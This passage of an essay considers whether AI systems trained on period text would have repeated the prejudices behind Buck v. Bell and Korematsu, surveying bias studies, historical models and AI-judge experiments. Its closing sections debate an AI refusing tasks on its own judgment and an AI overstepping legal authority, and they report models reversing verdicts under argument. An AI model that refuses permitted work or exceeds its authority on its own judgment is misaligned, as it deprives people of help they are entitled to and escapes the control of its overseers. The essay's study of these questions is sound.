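The clearest case of a model reproducing prejudice against a particular group comes from Poland. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and gave two of them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia." The smaller of the two continued with a stock figure of hostile journalism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger produced demographic prose with made-up numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, only 82,000 in the whole province.

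The earlier prompt had named the topic, so Kocur also tried 2,577 openings that mentioned no group. About 12 percent of the continuations (320) brought up a national, ethnic or religious group anyway. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced, which is too few to establish a rate. The type of prompt matters for an AI that decides cases, because a model can seem harmless in ordinary use and still produce prejudice when the subject comes up, as it always does in a case like *Korematsu*.

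Models that learn from later text are not always less prejudiced. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) further trained three modern models on bestselling fiction, making a separate version for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then had each version finish sentences, such as one about a company's chief executive, fifty times each. In one model's answers, women made up 8 percent of chief executives after training on the 1950s books and 22 percent after training on the 2010s books. But the share of mathematicians who were Black fell from 28 percent to 6 percent, and the share of answers that blamed a Muslim for defacing a monument rose from 22 percent to 48 percent.

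These percentages rest on fifty answers each and measure associations in popular novels, not moral judgments. The novels all appeared after both rulings. Still, the results suggest that an AI trained on the latest writing may not have the best values so far, because prejudice against one group can grow while prejudice against another declines.

A research group in Zurich has built Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff dates. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that models of this kind reproduce the "normative judgments" of a period more reliably than modern models told only to imitate it. A daily.dev summary of the project gives the cutoffs as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The 1929 model's training text therefore runs past *Buck*, and the 1946 model's runs past *Korematsu*. The 1913 model stops before *Buck* and the 1939 model before *Korematsu*, so they are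 more useful for finding out what a system would have said without the Court's example.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a model on questions about sterilization or internment, and no known published test has done so. The idea is plausible, though, and *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* suggests combining historical models to simulate past decisions, including legal cases.

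A good test would use a model whose training text ends before the ruling. Talkie is a poor choice for *Buck* because its cutoff falls more than three years after the decision and its training text includes case law, so an answer in Virginia's favor might only repeat Holmes's opinion. It is also a poor choice for internment, since Levine and colleagues found that their filters had missed some later text, and the model can give details of the Second World War. A model with a 1913 cutoff would be better for sterilization, and one with a 1939 cutoff would be better for internment.

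The researchers could then give the 1913 model four versions of Buck's case. Two would tell it to uphold the law if a reasonable legislator could have passed it, and two would tell it to decide for itself. Under each instruction, one version would contain only Virginia's evidence and the other would add what Lombardo later found about Buck's schooling and family. If the model approved the operation in all four versions, that would favor the shared-prejudice explanation. If it approved only under the deferential instruction, that would favor the deference explanation, and if its verdict changed with the record, that would point to false information. For internment, they could keep the facts the same but describe the people removed as having German rather than Japanese ancestry.

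They would also need a modern model for comparison. Levine and colleagues have built one for talkie, a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on web text. The researchers would have to disguise the cases, because modern writing condemns both rulings so often that a modern model might recognize them and repeat the condemnation.

The historical models may not be capable enough to apply an instruction about deferring to a legislature, since they struggle with multiple-choice science questions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several of them on a set of such questions where guessing would score about 25 percent. Their own model, whose training data stops at 1913, scored 43 percent and talkie scored 56 percent, while a modern model less than a third of talkie's size scored 77 percent.

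Telling a powerful modern model to answer as a judge of 1927 would not solve the problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism? (2025)* reports that showing a modern model examples of period writing was generally ineffective. Further training on a few hundred examples worked better, but readers could still tell the imitations from real period writing. Even talkie reproduces a general past better than a particular decade. In tests reported in *Chronologic (2026)*, it matched the style of a given decade only modestly well, and less well than some recent general-purpose models. Its training text covers about a century, much of it from before anyone had passed a sterilization law.

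Historical models also learn only from what people printed and libraries kept. Yakura and colleagues warn that this over-represents literate and well-connected people, and that such a model should not stand in for what "people in 1930" believed. This bias may be less of a problem for the Supreme Court, since the justices were themselves well-connected men who read what other such men published. It is a serious problem for anyone who expects an AI to reflect Carrie Buck's view of the case, because people in her position left hardly any writing for a model to learn from.

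### Would the era's dissenters have helped?

The era's writing also included dissent. A model trained in 1927 could have learned from the Catholic press, Garrison's opinion in New Jersey and Darrow's attack on eugenics, as well as from the eugenicists. When sampled repeatedly on euthanasia and on spanking children, Talkie produced substantial support for both sides, which shows that a model can retain more than one side of a dispute.

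A system that decides cases has to return one verdict, though, and unless its trainers intervene, that will tend to be the one its training text makes most likely. Some dissent would have been missing from that text. The Oregon ruling against sterilization appears in no official law report, and if Cohen is right that most skeptical scientists kept quiet, there would have been no record of their doubts to train on. An AI would then have overestimated how much experts agreed, for the same reason a judge reading the literature would have.

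A better hope is that the era's own principles could correct its prejudices. In the conversations that Yakura and colleagues recorded, people often pointed out to talkie that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups in ways that contradicted that principle. Justice Murphy exposed the same kind of contradiction in *Korematsu* without relying on any principle that was new in 1944. A more capable model might notice such contradictions unprompted. It might also explain them away, as Holmes did when he answered the equal protection claim by arguing that sterilizing more people would bring equality nearer.

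### Would later training have helped?

Developers can change a model's behavior after it has learned from its original text, as talkie's developers did when they turned it into a conversation partner. They had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate how well talkie followed instructions, and trained it toward the higher-rated answers. Its average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Levine and colleagues admit that this "inevitably shapes" its behavior in modern ways, and a smaller early version answered in lists after this training, like a modern chatbot. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of their 1913 model by accepting only training answers made almost entirely of words from the period source.

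An AI need not keep the values of the text it started from, but the people who correct it also belong to an era. A company that wanted to improve an AI's ethics in 1927 would probably have asked eminent doctors, scientists and reformers to rate its answers, and support for eugenics was especially strong among them. Oregon's voters and the Catholic clergy would have been better teachers on this subject, but few respectable companies would have thought to ask them. Training by experts could have made the AI more favorable to sterilization than the newspapers it had learned from.

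Using other AI systems as the teachers doesn't remove the difficulty. Kocur had five contemporary models judge an earlier set of 301 continuations against a written definition of prejudice, and the model that found prejudice most often did so 6.3 times as often as the one that found it least.

*What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude (2026)*, a blog post about the document Anthropic wrote to guide its chatbot, argues that judges and AI systems raise opposite worries. The worry about unelected judges is that they will replace the people's judgment with their own, while the worry about an AI is that it will mechanically follow patterns that encode old biases instead of reflecting considered human judgment. The distinction is reasonable, but it would not have protected Buck, because many of the people who had considered heredity most carefully in 1927 favored sterilizing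 her.

### Deferring to a prejudiced law

An AI that follows the law can inherit the same prejudices from legislators, who belong to their era too. It may even inherit older ones. States kept sterilizing people in institutions until the mid-1970s, long after most scientists had abandoned the theory behind the laws. An AI that deferred to those laws in 1970 would have acted on the beliefs of the 1920s.

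Coan and Surden (2025), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, describe a relevant and long-running dispute among lawyers. Some want to keep judges' moral views out of constitutional cases as far as possible, and Thayer's rule is one way to do it. Their opponents answer that deciding when to defer is itself a moral choice that somebody has to defend. They also ask why the living should defer to the dead. The law professor David Strauss, whom Coan and Surden cite, observes that Americans would never let voters in Norway or Canada settle their constitutional disputes, although Americans today have more in common with those voters than with the people who wrote most of the Constitution.

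An AI's developer decides how deferential it should be, and does so with the moral views of the developer's own time. A developer in 1927 who admired the new science of heredity might have thought it obvious that a public health AI should defer to state boards of doctors.

Telling an AI system to follow the law doesn't keep its values out of the result. Some judges and scholars have proposed using language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal words, hoping to make rulings more objective. Pruss and Allen reply that people still have to use discretion to get from a model's output to a meaning. The problem would have been severe in Virginia, where the order against Buck depended on the phrase "socially inadequate offspring." Any person or machine applying that phrase had to decide most of what it meant.

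### Experiments with AI judges

Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus, two systems from 2024, to decide the questions from two recent Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on race in college admissions. When given no instructions about method, both systems followed the Court's existing precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to follow the original public meaning of the Constitution, both voted to overrule those precedents. Both then reversed their decisions in every case when given standard counterarguments.

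The default in this experiment was to defer to earlier judges, which is different from deferring to a legislature. In 1927 the two kinds of deference supported opposite outcomes, because Virginia's legislature wanted sterilization but most courts that had ruled on such laws had rejected them. An AI that gave those rulings heavy weight could have sided with Buck without any moral insight of its own, although none of them bound the Supreme Court.

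The reversals are more worrying for anyone who wants an AI to rely on its own judgment. If a model changes its verdict whenever someone argues with it, the side with the better advocate will usually win, and in Buck's trial that was Virginia. Far more capable models have replaced the two in this experiment, and they may be steadier, but a steady model that had heard only Virginia's side would not have helped Buck much.

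In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked four later models to forecast the Supreme Court's ruling in every case argued in its 2025 term. The models did surprisingly well on some aspects, though the usual measures overstated their performance. But skill at forecasting rulings reveals nothing about how a model would decide the cases itself, or about its values. A model that perfectly forecast the Court of 1927 would have predicted a win for Virginia, even if it would have ruled for Buck on its own judgment.

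### When the law is better than the AI's judgment

Deference changes what an AI does only when its judgment differs from the law. An AI that shares the law's prejudice will therefore reach the same result whether or not it defers. The argument that an AI would inherit its era's prejudices shows only that less deference may not help. A claim that less deference would do harm also requires evidence that the AI's judgment is worse than the law it would otherwise follow.

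Officials in the two episodes stood in each of these positions:

| Official | Law or superior's decision | His own view | If he deferred | If he followed his own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Priddy, before 1924 | No Virginia law allowed eugenic sterilization | In favor | Patients spared | Patients sterilized (what happened) |
| Francis Biddle, 1942 | The President approved the removal | Thought it unnecessary | No further opposition (what happened) | Continued opposition |
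| Oliver Wendell Holmes, 1927 | Virginia's law allowed sterilization | In favor | Law upheld | Law upheld |

The best warning against a less deferential AI is Priddy, who sterilized patients before any statute permitted it. Virginia's law was better than his judgment until the legislature changed it. Even then, the statute allowed but did not require superintendents to seek sterilizations, so an official who obeyed it perfectly still had to choose which patients to seek them for.

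Biddle's case is the best argument for less deference, because he was right about the removal and gave way anyway. An AI in his place that trusted its own judgment more would have kept objecting.

Neither man could have relied on his confidence to tell whether he was right, because Priddy was at least as sure of himself as Biddle. But Priddy acted on his own judgment by doing something to other people that the law did not allow, while Biddle needed only to withhold his support. Justice Jackson drew a similar line in *Korematsu* when he argued that courts should not enforce the exclusion but did not ask them to stop the Army. An AI that could refuse to take part in what it judged wrong, but could not exceed its legal authority, would have avoided Priddy's mistake and could still have opposed the removal.

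An AI that refuses a task out of prejudice can also harm people. If a clerk in 1944 had refused to process Mitsuye Endo's release from her camp because he distrusted people of Japanese ancestry, he would have been declining to take part in what he thought was wrong. His refusal would also have left her confined. The distinction between refusing and acting works well only where doing nothing leaves people safe.

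Modern AI systems also pose a danger that no single judge does, because they are less independent of one another than judges are. The courts that ruled on sterilization before *Buck* disagreed, partly because different people sat on them, and Carrie Buck's lawyer could cite the judges who had ruled against it. Levine and colleagues point out that nearly all modern AI systems learned from the web, directly or through other models. Madhusudan and colleagues found that three models from different companies gave similar answers about men and women after training on the same novels. If courts and agencies in every state had relied on systems like these in the 1920s, their agreement could have looked like independent confirmation even though it came from training on the same books.
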